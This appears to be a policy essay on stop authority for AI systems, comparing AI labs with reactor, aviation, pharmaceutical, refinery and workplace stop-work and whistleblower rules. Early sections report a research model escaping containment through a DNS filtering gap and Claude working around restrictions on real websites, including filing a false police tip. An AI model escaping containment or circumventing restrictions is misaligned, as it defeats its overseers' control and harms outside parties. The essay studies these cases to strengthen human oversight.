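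This comes close to stop authority. The teams can act on unresolved doubt without proving that the model is dangerous, and the published rule doesn't require them to ask an executive first. But their authority is narrower than the refinery operator's. It applies only after the detectors have raised an alarm, so it doesn't help an engineer who is worried about something the detectors missed. The rule also gives the job to three teams at once, and each might wait for another to act. It covers only research, so it doesn't authorize anyone to withdraw a model that the public is using.

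### Two and a half hours in September

A month later, on September 20, another model escaped. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that this internal research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, and got out of a restricted training environment. It ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, according to Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026). Under the August targets, staff would receive an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging a problem and have another 30 minutes to clear it, so a pause should follow within about an hour. The kill switch failed, according to TechSpot, and giving staff more authority would not have fixed that. OpenAI paused training again afterward.

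In November OpenAI described a new central system for tracking and stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts it if the system itself goes down. The 35 seconds don't include the time people need to notice a problem and agree on what to do. OpenAI has automated that decision for one type of emergency. Work stops if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

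### Anthropic and the live internet

When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic held that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require one, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It explained in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

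Anthropic acted on a pattern of behavior whose impact it considered minimal, rather than waiting for serious damage. It also limited the stop, allowing evaluations to continue without the live internet. But it took about two months to detect and report a false tip about a murder that one of the models had submitted to a Philadelphia police website in July. Even an employee with full stop authority could not have intervened during that time without knowing what the model was doing.

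### A pause that staff can start

Researchers have urged AI companies for several years to prepare for emergency stops. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) draws on how cybersecurity teams respond to incidents. It proposes that developers set up dedicated teams and plan a range of measures in advance, from restricting certain users or features to shutting a model down. The proposal is meant to help the company act quickly, and it leaves open how junior the person who starts the process may be.

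An AI company could borrow from California's refinery rule by designating one engineer per shift as the operator in charge of each large training run. That engineer could halt the run for a limited time, such as a day, without waiting for an alarm, and the executives who now approve development would decide whether to restart it. Similarly, a designated tester could place a short hold on a launch.

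The written record that the refinery rule requires might matter as much as the power to halt. If OpenAI had applied such a rule to GPT-4o, it would have recorded each tester's doubts as a recommendation, along with the name of whoever decided to launch anyway. After a few dozen launches, the company would know how often its testers' doubts were right, which it would need to know before giving them a veto.

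The comparison with refineries has limits. A refinery operator has instruments that measure temperature and pressure against known safe ranges. An engineer watching a training run relies on detectors that flag suspicious behavior, and has far less experience of what a dangerous reading looks like. Companies would probably have to start with a few clear triggers, such as unexplained network traffic or a model disabling its own monitoring, and add others as they learn.

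### What the companies could object

Secrecy is a likely objection, because someone deciding whether to stop a model may need information the company keeps from most of its staff. Anthropic used to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance, but in July 2026 it cut the guaranteed readership to 200, partly because the company was growing. This restriction weakens the case for letting any employee halt any model, but it is a much weaker argument against giving that power to some of those 200 people, or to engineers who already see everything a particular run does. OpenAI has also begun to admit outside assessors to its premises, so it evidently believes it can manage some access to sensitive work.

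Stops are also expensive. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models use. Idle chips would add to the expense. But a two-week pause, like the one executives ordered in August, lasts as long as 672 half-hour pauses of the same run, so staff could raise many false alarms before the short pauses cost as much. The comparison is rough because restarting a large run also takes time, and frequent interruptions could teach people to ignore alarms.

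The companies also disagree about when a pause is justified, as Anthropic's response to OpenAI in August showed. Anthropic argues in its policy that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace and the world could end up less safe. This is a serious argument against one company stopping development for months, but a weak one against halting a single job for an afternoon, which would hardly change the company's competitive position. Within a company, the corresponding worry is that one nervous engineer could overrule a hundred colleagues. Limiting how long a halt can last, and leaving executives the authority to restart the job, would mostly address that worry.

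The strongest objection to an emergency power to halt a model is disruption to users, at least for models already on the market. An engineer who switches off a public model may also switch off a hospital's triage system without knowing whether anyone there is ready to take over, whereas pausing a training run only inconveniences her colleagues. For public products, the power could be limited to milder measures, such as disabling one feature or restoring the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The hospital would then still have a triage system, running on a version of the model it had used before.

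## How do other safety-critical professions give one qualified person the power to stop?

A reactor operator in the United States can shut down the plant without asking a manager. An airline captain can turn back, a designated expert at a European drug manufacturer can keep a batch of medicine off the market, and the operator in charge of a refinery unit in California can halt it. Reactor operators and captains hold personal licenses. EU law sets the drug expert's qualifications but doesn't create a separate exam, and refineries decide for themselves who is qualified. In all these jobs, many of the conditions that require a stop are written down in advance, so the person in charge rarely has to decide without guidance.

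### Reactor operators

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses individuals either as operators, who may work the controls that directly change a reactor's power, or as senior operators, who may also direct other operators. The requirements are in *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations.

A candidate can take the exam only if the company that plans to employ them requests it in writing and shows that it needs another operator. A physician must examine the candidate, and the candidate must have carried out at least five significant control actions that affect the reactor's power, either at the plant or on a simulator that reproduces its control room. The written exam draws its questions from 14 subjects, from reactor physics to emergency procedures, and senior operators are tested on seven more. Companies may write and grade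 this exam themselves if the NRC approves it first. Candidates must also pass an operating test, which combines a walk through the plant with exercises, usually in the simulator.

After that, operators take an operating test every year and a written exam in each training cycle, which lasts up to two years. They practice shutting down the plant every year, and at least every two years they practice an emergency shutdown and handling a malfunction in an automatic system that controls the reactor. An operator who works fewer than seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts in a quarter must spend 40 hours under supervision before taking the controls again. By comparison, the EU AI Act would let a hospital appoint an overseer who has never halted the triage system, even in a drill.

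Section 50.54 in the eCFR requires a licensed operator at the controls whenever the reactor is running, and a senior operator in the control room. Only licensed operators may use the controls, with narrow exceptions such as supervised trainees. Anyone who wants to operate other equipment that can affect the reactor's power needs the consent of the operator at the controls, so a maintenance chief can't start work on such equipment if the operator objects.

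Neither set of rules explicitly says that an operator may shut down the reactor on her own judgment. That permission appears in the companies' procedures, which the NRC inspects. The NRC's *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text for the agency's inspectors, describes typical procedures. Whenever the reactor's safety is in jeopardy, operators are expected to trip it, which stops the chain reaction, without asking permission. Routine changes in power require a supervisor's approval, and a second licensed operator should check them.

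Operators often don't have to decide whether a danger is serious enough to shut down the reactor, because each plant's license contains technical specifications that set limits. eCFR's *§ 50.36 Technical specifications* explains how they work. Safety limits on measurements such as pressure protect the barriers around the radioactive material, and a reactor that exceeds one must shut down. Automatic devices must be set to act before the reactor exceeds a safety limit. Other limits specify the minimum working equipment, and a plant that falls below them must shut down or follow a permitted remedy until it has fixed the problem.

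The manual also covers equipment that is deteriorating but has not yet reached a limit. A team of operators and engineers sets interim limits, decides what to do at each one, and submits the plan to management for approval. A hospital could likewise tighten its threshold for halting the triage system once the system began to triage an occasional patient incorrectly.

A manager without a license can't legally take over the controls and keep the reactor running. The manager could still pressure the operator, but an operator who gave in and broke the plant's limits would risk her own license.

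In an emergency, Section 50.54 allows a nuclear plant to depart from its license when this is immediately necessary to protect the public and no adequate alternative within the rules is apparent. A senior operator must approve the departure first, and NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains that this is the minimum rank for approval. The plant doesn't need the NRC's permission, but it must report what it did within an hour. An AI operator might need a similar power. For instance, if a hospital's rules required its AI triage system to stay on during a staff shortage, a nurse with only the authority those rules gave her could not turn it off, even if it was failing badly.

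Who can restart a reactor depends on why it stopped. If it exceeded a safety limit, only the NRC can authorize a restart. After an earthquake strong enough to require a shutdown, plants built to the newer seismic criteria must first show the NRC that there is no functional damage to anything they need for safe operation. If an operator trips the reactor as a precaution, before it exceeds a safety limit, the first requirement doesn't apply, and the company can normally restart under its own procedures with a senior operator on site. This makes a precautionary stop much less disruptive than one that requires the regulator's approval to undo.

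The NRC can suspend or revoke a license for false statements, rule violations, drug use, or any conduct it considers a hazard to safe operation. The employer can also end a license. It lasts six years and applies only to the plant for which the NRC issued it, but it expires early if the holder leaves the company or the company decides she no longer needs it. An operator who is fired after an unpopular shutdown therefore loses her license as well as her job, even if the NRC thinks she was right. A license meant to strengthen AI operators against their employers should not depend on the employer in this way.

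### Reactors that depend less on people

New American reactors can follow a different set of rules, called Part 53. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* reports that the NRC's commissioners approved the rules on March 26, 2026. The older routes remain open, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

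The new rules distinguish plants that need human action to limit the consequences of an accident from plants designed not to need it. Under eCFR's *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements*, plants in the second group can use "generally licensed" reactor operators. An NRC general license takes effect by regulation for anyone who meets its conditions, without the agency issuing one to each person. These operators can still approve an emergency departure from the plant's license, and people without any license still can't work the controls.

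However, Part 53 reduces other parts of the operator's role. People can operate other equipment that affects the reactor's power as long as a licensed person is monitoring the plant, but the wording no longer requires that person's consent. When a plant adjusts its output to demand, either an automated system or a person must be able to refuse a demand that would endanger the plant.

The NRC in effect matches the license to how much depends on the person holding it. The same reasoning would put licensed AI operators where no automatic safeguard is likely to catch a failure. It would also give companies a reason to build better safeguards, since they would then need fewer licensed staff. But it would be harder to show that AI safeguards work, because an AI provider would have to rely much more on tests, while a reactor designer can often show from physics that a plant will cool itself.

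### Captains and dispatchers

US aviation regulations make the captain the final authority over the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency that requires immediate action, she can break the flight rules as far as necessary for safety. An airline captain who does so must send the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a written report through her company within ten days of returning to her home base.

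A captain at a US airline must be at least 23 and normally have 1,500 hours of flight time. She must pass written and practical tests, qualify on the type of aircraft she will fly, and have 1,000 hours of airline or comparable experience before taking command. After that, she must pass regular medical exams and proficiency checks. The FAA calls the credential a certificate, but it is a license in the ordinary sense because nobody can command an airliner without it.

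An aircraft can't stop in midair, so a captain's stop authority is mainly the power not to continue as planned. She can refuse to depart, abandon a takeoff, divert to another airport, or break off a landing and try again. Crews break off landings less often than their airlines' procedures require. The safe state is usually on the ground, which may take hours to reach from over an ocean.

Some of the triggers are precise. Airlines must meet minimum requirements for weather and fuel reserves, and if one engine of a twin-engine airliner fails, the captain must land at the suitable airport nearest in flying time. She must also end a flight if the aircraft becomes unairworthy. She has to use her judgment for everything else, such as a passenger's worsening illness or a smell of smoke that comes and goes.

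On scheduled flights, the captain shares some of this responsibility with a dispatcher, who plans and follows the flight from the ground. Dispatchers hold their own FAA certificates, for which they must pass written and practical tests after a training course or relevant experience. Before departure, the captain and the dispatcher sign a release, and each may sign only if both believe the flight can be made safely, so either can stop it from leaving. The airline could look for another captain willing to go, but it would also need a dispatcher to agree.

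Once the aircraft is in the air, the captain makes the final decision. If she or the dispatcher believes the flight can't be completed safely, she may not continue toward the destination unless she thinks there is no safer option. She must normally obey air traffic control too, but may deviate from its instructions in an emergency.

This division of labor would suit some AI systems. The nurse sees the patients in front of her, while a technician at the provider might see that the same error has appeared in four hospitals. Under an airline-style rule, either could block use of the system before a shift, and a warning from the technician would require the nurse to stop using it unless she judged that stopping would be more dangerous.

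A captain who has diverted can't restart the flight alone. The dispatcher must authorize the next departure, and if the aircraft needed repairs, a qualified person must approve its return to service. The captain can also stop only her own flight. When the Boeing 737 MAX turned out to have a design fault, regulators had to ground the type.

The FAA can retest a pilot at any time and can suspend or revoke her certificate if safety requires it. She can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, though an emergency order usually takes effect while the appeal is pending. Unlike a reactor operator's license, the certificate remains valid when she changes employers, so a captain who falls out with her airline over a canceled flight keeps it, though she may have trouble finding another job.

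### The Qualified Person

A batch of medicine made in the EU stays in quarantine until one expert, known as a Qualified Person, certifies it. Directive 2001/83/EC, the main EU law on human medicines, requires every manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person permanently available. That person must confirm in a register that each batch was made and checked as the law and the product's marketing authorization require.

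The Qualified Person has a launch veto over each batch of medicine. If she does nothing, because she is ill or can't decide, the batch doesn't ship. The nurse is in the opposite position, since the triage system keeps ranking patients until somebody intervenes.

A Qualified Person generally needs a university degree of at least four years in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry, biology or a closely related subject, and two years of practical experience with an authorized manufacturer. A longer degree can reduce the experience required. The directive doesn't require a further exam. National regulators look at the person's qualifications when they authorize the manufacturer, so the status is partly a personal qualification and partly a condition of the company's permit.

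Much of a Qualified Person's judgment rests on written specifications. Annex 16 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice lets her certify a batch after something unexpected happened in production, but only if the batch still meets its registered specifications and an assessment shows that the deviation didn't matter. She can't certify a batch that fails them, even if hospitals are running short. She doesn't test the tablets herself. Annex 16 lets her rely on the factory's quality system and on colleagues' work, as long as she has continuing reason to trust them.

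If a Qualified Person refuses to certify a batch of medicine, nobody else in the company can lawfully release it, although a company with several Qualified Persons could ask another to certify it. She can certify the batch later if the manufacturer corrects the problem in a way the authorization permits. Her veto is of little use once the medicine has been sold, because recalls are mainly the responsibility of the company and the regulator.

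EU countries must ensure that Qualified Persons do their duty, through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct. They may temporarily suspend a Qualified Person as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin. The details vary by country, including how closely a suspension resembles the loss of a license.

A triage system would be useless if someone had to approve every ranking, because patients can't wait that long. But updates to the model could be delayed, so a hospital could require a named person to certify each one against a set of past cases before it replaces the version in use. If she refused, the old version would keep running. Her power would be similar to the short hold that a tester at OpenAI might have placed on the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, except that the hospital's update couldn't go ahead without her approval.

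### The refinery operator in charge

The operator in charge of a California refinery unit qualifies through her employer and doesn't need a state license. The refinery standard, Section 5189.1 of the state's industrial safety orders, sets what the employer's training must cover and requires refresher training at least every three years, but the state doesn't examine the operator.

Under California's refinery safety standard, the operator in charge of a unit can shut down all or part of it because of a "process safety hazard", a broad term that leaves room for her judgment. Her employer's written procedures must also specify the unit's operating limits, the consequences of exceeding them, and the conditions that require an emergency shutdown. The state adopted the standard after a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, where workers had been examining a leaking pipe while the unit kept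 running. Before letting people near a leak, an employer must now isolate the equipment, shut down the process, or have procedures that are at least as safe.

Other employees can only recommend a shutdown, and the standard doesn't give the qualified person's supervisor a veto. It also doesn't specify how long her order lasts or who may end it. It requires written procedures for restarting after an emergency shutdown, but no outside body has to approve the restart. A supervisor who disagrees with her decision could probably restart the unit as soon as the procedures allow.

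The refinery operator also has no license to lose. Her employer can withdraw her designation, and the state can penalize the company if it ignores the standard. This is simpler than the NRC's system and probably fits each refinery better, since the people who train the operator know the unit. But there is no outside examiner to notice if a refinery designates operators who are poorly trained or unlikely to object.

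| | Reactor operator | Airline captain | Qualified Person | Refinery operator in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qualification** | License for one plant, after written and operating tests | License, flight hours and aircraft type rating | Degree and experience set by EU law | Employer's training and designation |
| **What the person may stop** | The reactor | Her own flight | A batch before release | All or part of a unit |
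| **Trigger** | Written limits or danger to the reactor | Written limits or her own judgment | Failure to meet legal requirements or specifications | Written limits or a process safety hazard |
| **Who may overrule** | No unlicensed manager may take the controls | Nobody in an emergency | Nobody may release the batch without certification | The standard gives nobody a veto |
| **Who may restart** | The company, or the NRC after a breach of a safety limit | Captain and dispatcher together, after any repairs | A Qualified Person, once the batch complies | The employer, under written procedures |
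| **How the person can lose the position** | NRC action, expiry or leaving the employer | FAA action, with a right of appeal | Suspension under national rules | Employer withdraws the designation |

### What AI operators would need

Each of these people is responsible for a reactor, a flight, a batch, or a processing unit, all of which have clear boundaries. To the nurse, a triage system in one emergency department has similarly clear boundaries, but the model behind it is less clearly bounded because the provider can change it without changing anything she sees. The NRC requires simulators used for certain license training to reflect the reactor's most recent load of fuel, and operators have to keep up with changes in the plant's design. An AI license would need an equivalent rule for updates, because otherwise the nurse's qualification could be for a version that is no longer in use.

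A general-purpose chatbot has no such boundaries, which is a common objection to comparing AI with nuclear technology. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that make the comparison. She argues that it can be useful even where the technologies differ, because we can learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Here the difference suggests licensing people for a particular use, such as emergency triage, because no exam could sensibly cover everything a general-purpose model might do.

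High-risk AI has safe states in some settings but not in others. A quarantined batch of medicine can sit in a warehouse, and engineers know how to keep a reactor cool after shutdown. The triage system's safe state depends on staff who still practice ranking by hand. AI agents are even harder to stop safely. A refinery can't work around its own shutdown valve, but Perez warns that a capable agent may work around an attempt to halt it, and that stopping an agent at a single point may leave its activity running elsewhere.

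Written limits are less common. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) tested how models perform on data unlike their training data and found that performance declined gradually. Today's models are far more capable, but if their performance also declines gradually, there is no obvious point at which to set a limit. A developer can still choose a practical one, as OpenAI did with its half-hour rule, and revise it as evidence accumulates.

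The biggest gap is in settled knowledge. The NRC can examine people in 14 subjects because engineers broadly agree on how a reactor behaves. No comparable syllabus exists for supervising triage models, and one written today could be badly out of date before a six-year license expired. The parts of such a syllabus most likely to last concern people and procedures: how to notice automation bias, when to distrust an alert, and how to run the department without the system.

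A supporter of licensing could reply that reactor operators didn't have all of this at the start either, and that regulation helped to create it. The NRC's manual supports this. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, the agency required plants to improve their control rooms, base training on a systematic analysis of each job, and have an adviser with expertise in reactor physics on each shift. Operators also got emergency procedures based on symptoms, so they could act before they had worked out the cause. That last change would suit the nurse well, because she can see that patients are in the wrong order but can't know why.

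But the history also counts against the reply. Congress had required licenses for reactor operators since 1954, and the operators on duty at Three Mile Island held them, yet they misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling. Twenty-five years of licensing had not produced the training or procedures they needed, which came only after the partial meltdown. Even after the reforms, according to the manual, human error accounted for three of every four significant events in the commercial nuclear industry between 1995 and 1999. That figure shows that an exam can't be the only protection, but it doesn't show that licensing failed, because human error makes up a larger share of the remaining events as equipment improves.

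The written limits also came from regulating facilities and products rather than from licensing individuals. A reactor's safety limits are part of the plant's license, a medicine's specifications are part of its marketing authorization, and California obtained written operating limits from refineries without licensing their operators. Regulators could demand the same from AI providers and hospitals today. Individual licensing did add pressure to define the job, because the NRC couldn't examine operators without deciding what they had to know. A health regulator could start by asking hospitals to set out what a triage overseer must be able to notice and do, then use the answers to decide whether an exam would be worth having.

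## When may a worker without a license stop the work, and what protects the one who does?

Anyone working on an oil platform in US federal waters may order dangerous work to stop, with or without a license. In Sweden, a safety representative, usually an ordinary employee appointed by the union, can halt dangerous work until an inspector decides whether it may continue. Most American workers have only a right to refuse a task that could kill or seriously injure them. People who use these powers often have much weaker protection than the powers suggest. The new AI laws mainly protect people who report a danger, which doesn't help someone who switches the system off.

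### Refusing the work

The leading American case on the right to refuse began at a Whirlpool appliance factory in Marion, Ohio. Conveyors carried parts overhead, and a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor caught any that fell. Maintenance workers cleared the screen by standing on its frame and sometimes on the mesh. Several had fallen partly through, and on June 28, 1974, one fell to his death. Two of his colleagues, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, complained to the maintenance superintendent and then to the plant's safety director. Deemer also called the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The next night, their foreman ordered them to work on a section of the old screen. They refused, so the company sent them home without pay for the remaining six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

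A Labor Department regulation protected refusals of this kind, but Whirlpool argued that the department had no power to issue it. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the justices unanimously upheld the regulation. Garrahan (2016), in *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)*, a memo to OSHA's investigators, lists five conditions for a protected refusal:

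- The worker reasonably fears death or serious injury.
- The worker refuses in good faith.
- There is no reasonable alternative.
- There isn't enough time to remove the danger through normal enforcement, such as an OSHA inspection.
- Where possible, the worker has asked the employer to correct the danger and the employer has not done so.

OSHA's staff had trouble with this test. One complainant said his employer had told him to drive a forklift without training and fired him about ten minutes after he refused. OSHA dismissed his complaint because he hadn't called the agency first, without checking whether he'd had time to. The agency closed 165 complaints as unprotected refusals in fiscal 2014 and 138 the next year. Garrahan warns that staff often closed such cases without documenting the necessary facts.

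Even a valid refusal does little beyond keeping the worker out of danger. The U.S. Supreme Court pointed out that workers can't use the regulation to make the employer fix the hazard or clear other people out. The regulation would not have stopped Whirlpool from sending two other men onto the same screen, and it doesn't require the employer to pay workers for work they refuse.

The regulation covers only dangers to the worker who refuses, so it doesn't help the nurse if the triage system endangers a man with chest pain by putting him too far down the list.

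### Stopping everyone's work

Offshore workers have a much broader power to stop work. After the *Deepwater Horizon* explosion killed 11 people in 2010, US regulators required every offshore company to include stop-work authority in its safety program. Under the offshore rules in the eCFR, all personnel may stop work that poses an imminent risk of death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm.

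Anyone who receives an instruction to stop must comply immediately. The person in charge of the job then makes sure it stops in an orderly and safe way. Work can resume only when the person with "ultimate work authority", who is in charge of the whole facility, decides that the danger is over or never existed. The company must put that decision in writing. Workers learn the procedure during orientation and review it at safety meetings, but nobody has to pass an exam.

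During the rulemaking, one commenter wanted the task's immediate supervisor to decide when work could restart. The regulator refused, according to the Federal Register (2013), because the person with ultimate work authority is responsible for the safety of the whole facility. That person is also less likely to care about finishing one particular job on time. Others wanted workers to be able to stop work only for "significant" dangers, since most offshore work involves some danger. The regulator rejected this too, but let companies decide which activities and risks their programs needed to cover. A hospital with the same freedom could leave its triage system out of its program.

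The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government research agency, has a more detailed procedure for its own staff. NIST's *Stop Work* (2024) covers imminent danger of death or serious physical harm. If an employee can't immediately remove such a danger from her own activity, she must stop work and tell exposed co-workers to stop too. She must also keep others away, put up signs or barriers to prevent an accidental restart, and notify the line manager.

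The manager then evaluates her concern. If she was right, NIST must carry out or revise a formal hazard review and authorize the work again before it restarts. If the manager finds no imminent danger, he must explain why and can tell the staff to resume. An employee who still disagrees can ask the safety office to inspect.

The procedure for stopping other people's work is less clear. An employee who sees a danger must warn the people exposed and instruct them to stop, and if they carry on, she must report it to the chief safety officer. Another passage says she should "recommend" that people on a separate project stop, while a third requires staff to comply with co-workers' instructions to stop. Safety office staff can go further and issue an oral stop-work order, which the chief safety officer either lifts or replaces with a written one setting conditions for a restart.

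A hospital could adopt most of this procedure for its triage system. The nurse would turn off the ranking, tell her colleagues not to rely on it, and leave a notice on the screen so that the morning shift didn't switch it back on. But she would also need a way to challenge a manager who wanted to restart it too soon, even at night, when the hospital's safety office is probably closed.

Many American companies run similar programs, although OSHA doesn't require them. Eric Bertolet, a safety manager at the contractor group TOPCOR, told the human resources association SHRM that a worker who still considers a job unsafe when it restarts should get other work without retribution. That would protect the worker, but the job would resume over the worker's objection, much as it can after a refusal. Bertolet also warns against relying too heavily on these programs, because frequent stops are a sign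 of bigger safety problems.

### Safety representatives

Swedish law gives the power to halt other people's work to a smaller group, the safety representatives. Every workplace with at least five regular workers must have one. The local union normally appoints the representative, usually for three years, but the workers choose where there is no union with a collective agreement. Sweden has about 96,000 union-appointed representatives, according to *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (2024), a report by Arbetsmiljöverket, the Swedish work environment regulator.

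Under Sweden's Work Environment Act, a safety representative can halt work that poses an immediate and serious danger to workers' lives or health if the employer doesn't remove the danger. An employer who disagrees can refer the stop to the regulator, which decides whether the work must remain halted. The paper workers' union Pappers has a form for these stops, *Skyddsombudsstopp enligt 6 kap 7 § arbetsmiljölagen* (2024). It has spaces for the reason for the stop, the likely consequences of continuing, the time the stop began, whether the representative contacted management first, what management thought, and each side's signature.

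Employers referred 112 stops to Arbetsmiljöverket in 2025, up from 76 in 2024 and the most in five years, according to the regulator's annual report. The regulator carried out 51 inspections. In many other cases it got the two sides to agree on a solution, and it decided some from documents and phone calls alone. The report doesn't count stops that employers accepted or state how often the regulator upheld the ones it reviewed.

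These figures amount to roughly one referred stop a year for every 850 representatives. This suggests that representatives don't often stop work over their employers' objections. It could also mean they are too cautious, and some people avoid the role because they fear conflict with their managers.

Health and social care accounted for 36 of the referred stops, more than any other named sector. The most common reasons across all sectors were the indoor environment and threats and violence, so probably few of these stops involved software. Still, some employees in Swedish health care can already halt work over their managers' objections.

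Norwegian representatives have a similar power but may halt only as much work as needed to avert the danger. Their basic training normally takes at least 40 hours. In Sweden, the employer and the union share responsibility for training, but the Work Environment Act sets no minimum number of hours.

Australia comes closest to licensing its representatives. Under the model safety law that most states and territories have adopted, a representative can't order a stop before completing a five-day initial course. She must consult the employer first unless the danger is too urgent. Either side can then call in an inspector, and a court or tribunal can disqualify a representative who uses her powers for an improper purpose. An AI operator could take a similar five-day course on one system, which would be far easier to arrange than a professional license.

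| | Who can use it | What that person can halt | Whose danger counts | Who decides on a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US right to refuse** | Any employee | Only the employee's own work | The employee's | The employer, who can assign someone else |
| **US offshore rules** | Everyone on site | The dangerous activity | People's and the environment's | The person in charge of the facility |
| **NIST** | All staff | Their own activity, with weaker powers over other people's | People's at NIST workplaces | The line manager, or the chief safety officer after a safety office order |
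| **Swedish safety representative** | One or more workers per workplace | The dangerous work | Workers' | The two sides by agreement, or the regulator |

### What happens to the person afterward

The law protected Deemer and Cornwell, but establishing this took more than five and a half years. Even then, the U.S. Supreme Court left the trial court to decide whether they should get their six hours' pay. They couldn't bring the case themselves, because only the Labor Department can sue under this part of the workplace safety law. A worker has 30 days to complain to OSHA.

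Offshore rules require companies to grant stop-work authority "without fear of reprisal". If a company breaks this rule, the regulator can cite it, fine it, or begin proceedings to disqualify it from operating offshore. But the rules give a fired worker no way to get the job back. Some commenters told the regulator that fear of reprisal had made workers hesitate to use earlier, voluntary programs.

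In *Position Statement on CSB Notation Item 2018-02*, Engler (2017) urged his colleagues on the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, to vote against a staff proposal to close a recommendation for better protection of offshore workers. He wrote in a personal capacity. The board had recommended that offshore workers elect representatives who could issue enforceable stop-work orders and call in the regulator if a dispute remained unresolved, which would have been close to the Swedish system. It had also recommended a process for workers to seek redress after retaliation.

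Members of Congress proposed a whistleblower law for offshore workers in 2010 and reintroduced it five times through 2019, according to the law journal article *Whistleblower Protections for Oil*. The original bill would have protected workers who refused duties because they believed in good faith that the work could cause injury or public harm, such as an oil spill. Obama (2010) strongly supported the bill in *Statement of Administration Policy*. Workers who suffered retaliation could have received reinstatement, back pay, and compensatory and punitive damages. Whistleblower Network News' *Bill Offers Whistleblower Protections to Offshore Oil and Gas Workers* describes a later version, which also protected workers who refused duties in order to prevent a spill.

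The burden of proof can matter as much as the remedy. An employer who fires a nurse for turning off the triage system will probably give another reason, such as insubordination or lateness. Under OSHA's interpretation of the workplace safety law, the nurse would have to show that she would have kept her job if she hadn't engaged in protected activity. Many newer whistleblower laws require her to show only that the protected activity contributed to the decision. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway.

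A person who stops work also needs protection if the danger turns out not to be real. The American right to refuse covers a reasonable mistake, but a worker can lose their job if a court later finds that they acted unreasonably or in bad faith. In Sweden and Norway, safety representatives don't have to pay for losses that result from a stop. Australia gives representatives similar immunity if they act in good faith. For AI operators, protection from discipline might matter more than immunity from lawsuits, since a hospital is much more likely to fire a nurse for stopping work than to sue her for the losses.

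### Reporting an AI danger

California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that develop the most powerful AI models. They can tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

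Under SB 53, once a worker shows that the report contributed to the employer's decision, the employer bears the heavier burden of proof. Connecticut's 2026 act also protects people who report AI dangers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would do the same nationally. It would let workers complain to the Labor Department and, if the department took more than 180 days, sue in federal court for reinstatement and double back pay.

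SB 53 would probably cover an engineer on OpenAI's on-call team. Suppose she pauses a training job and then emails her manager that the model may be trying to escape. If the danger is severe enough, SB 53 protects the email but not the pause. If the company fired her and could prove that it would have done so for the pause alone, she would lose her case.

Garrahan tells OSHA's investigators to look separately at any safety complaint a worker made before refusing to work, even if the refusal itself was unprotected, and to test whether the employer's stated reason is a pretext. The same reasoning would favor an engineer who reported the problem before she paused the job. But if reporting first takes an hour, the delay could defeat the purpose of the pause.

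She might have a stronger case under an older California law that protects employees who refuse to take part in activity that would violate a statute or regulation. SB 53 requires large AI developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks, so if restarting the job would breach the framework, the engineer could argue that the older law protects her refusal. Her employer could still ask a colleague to restart it, and if the framework leaves the decision to executives, restarting the job may not breach it.

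The EU's general whistleblower directive protects a person who reports an infringement of the AI Act only if they have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. If the employer then treats them worse, the employer has to prove that this wasn't retaliation. But the Act's oversight duties for triage systems don't take effect until December 2027, so a hospital can't infringe them before then. Even after that, the directive will protect a nurse for reporting that the hospital kept a dangerous system running, but not for turning the system off.

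### An older law that protects action

An EU workplace safety directive from 1989 goes further than any of these AI laws. Article 8(5) of Directive 89/391 applies when workers face a serious and imminent danger to themselves or "other persons" and can't reach their immediate superior. Their employer must ensure that they can take appropriate steps to avoid the consequences, using their knowledge and the technical means available. Workers who do so must not suffer any disadvantage unless they were careless or negligent.

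This fits the nurse's situation well. A patient with chest pain who is ranked wrongly may be in serious and imminent danger, and turning off the ranking could be an appropriate step if her manager doesn't answer the phone. The protection covers her actions, so she wouldn't have to present the stop as a report.

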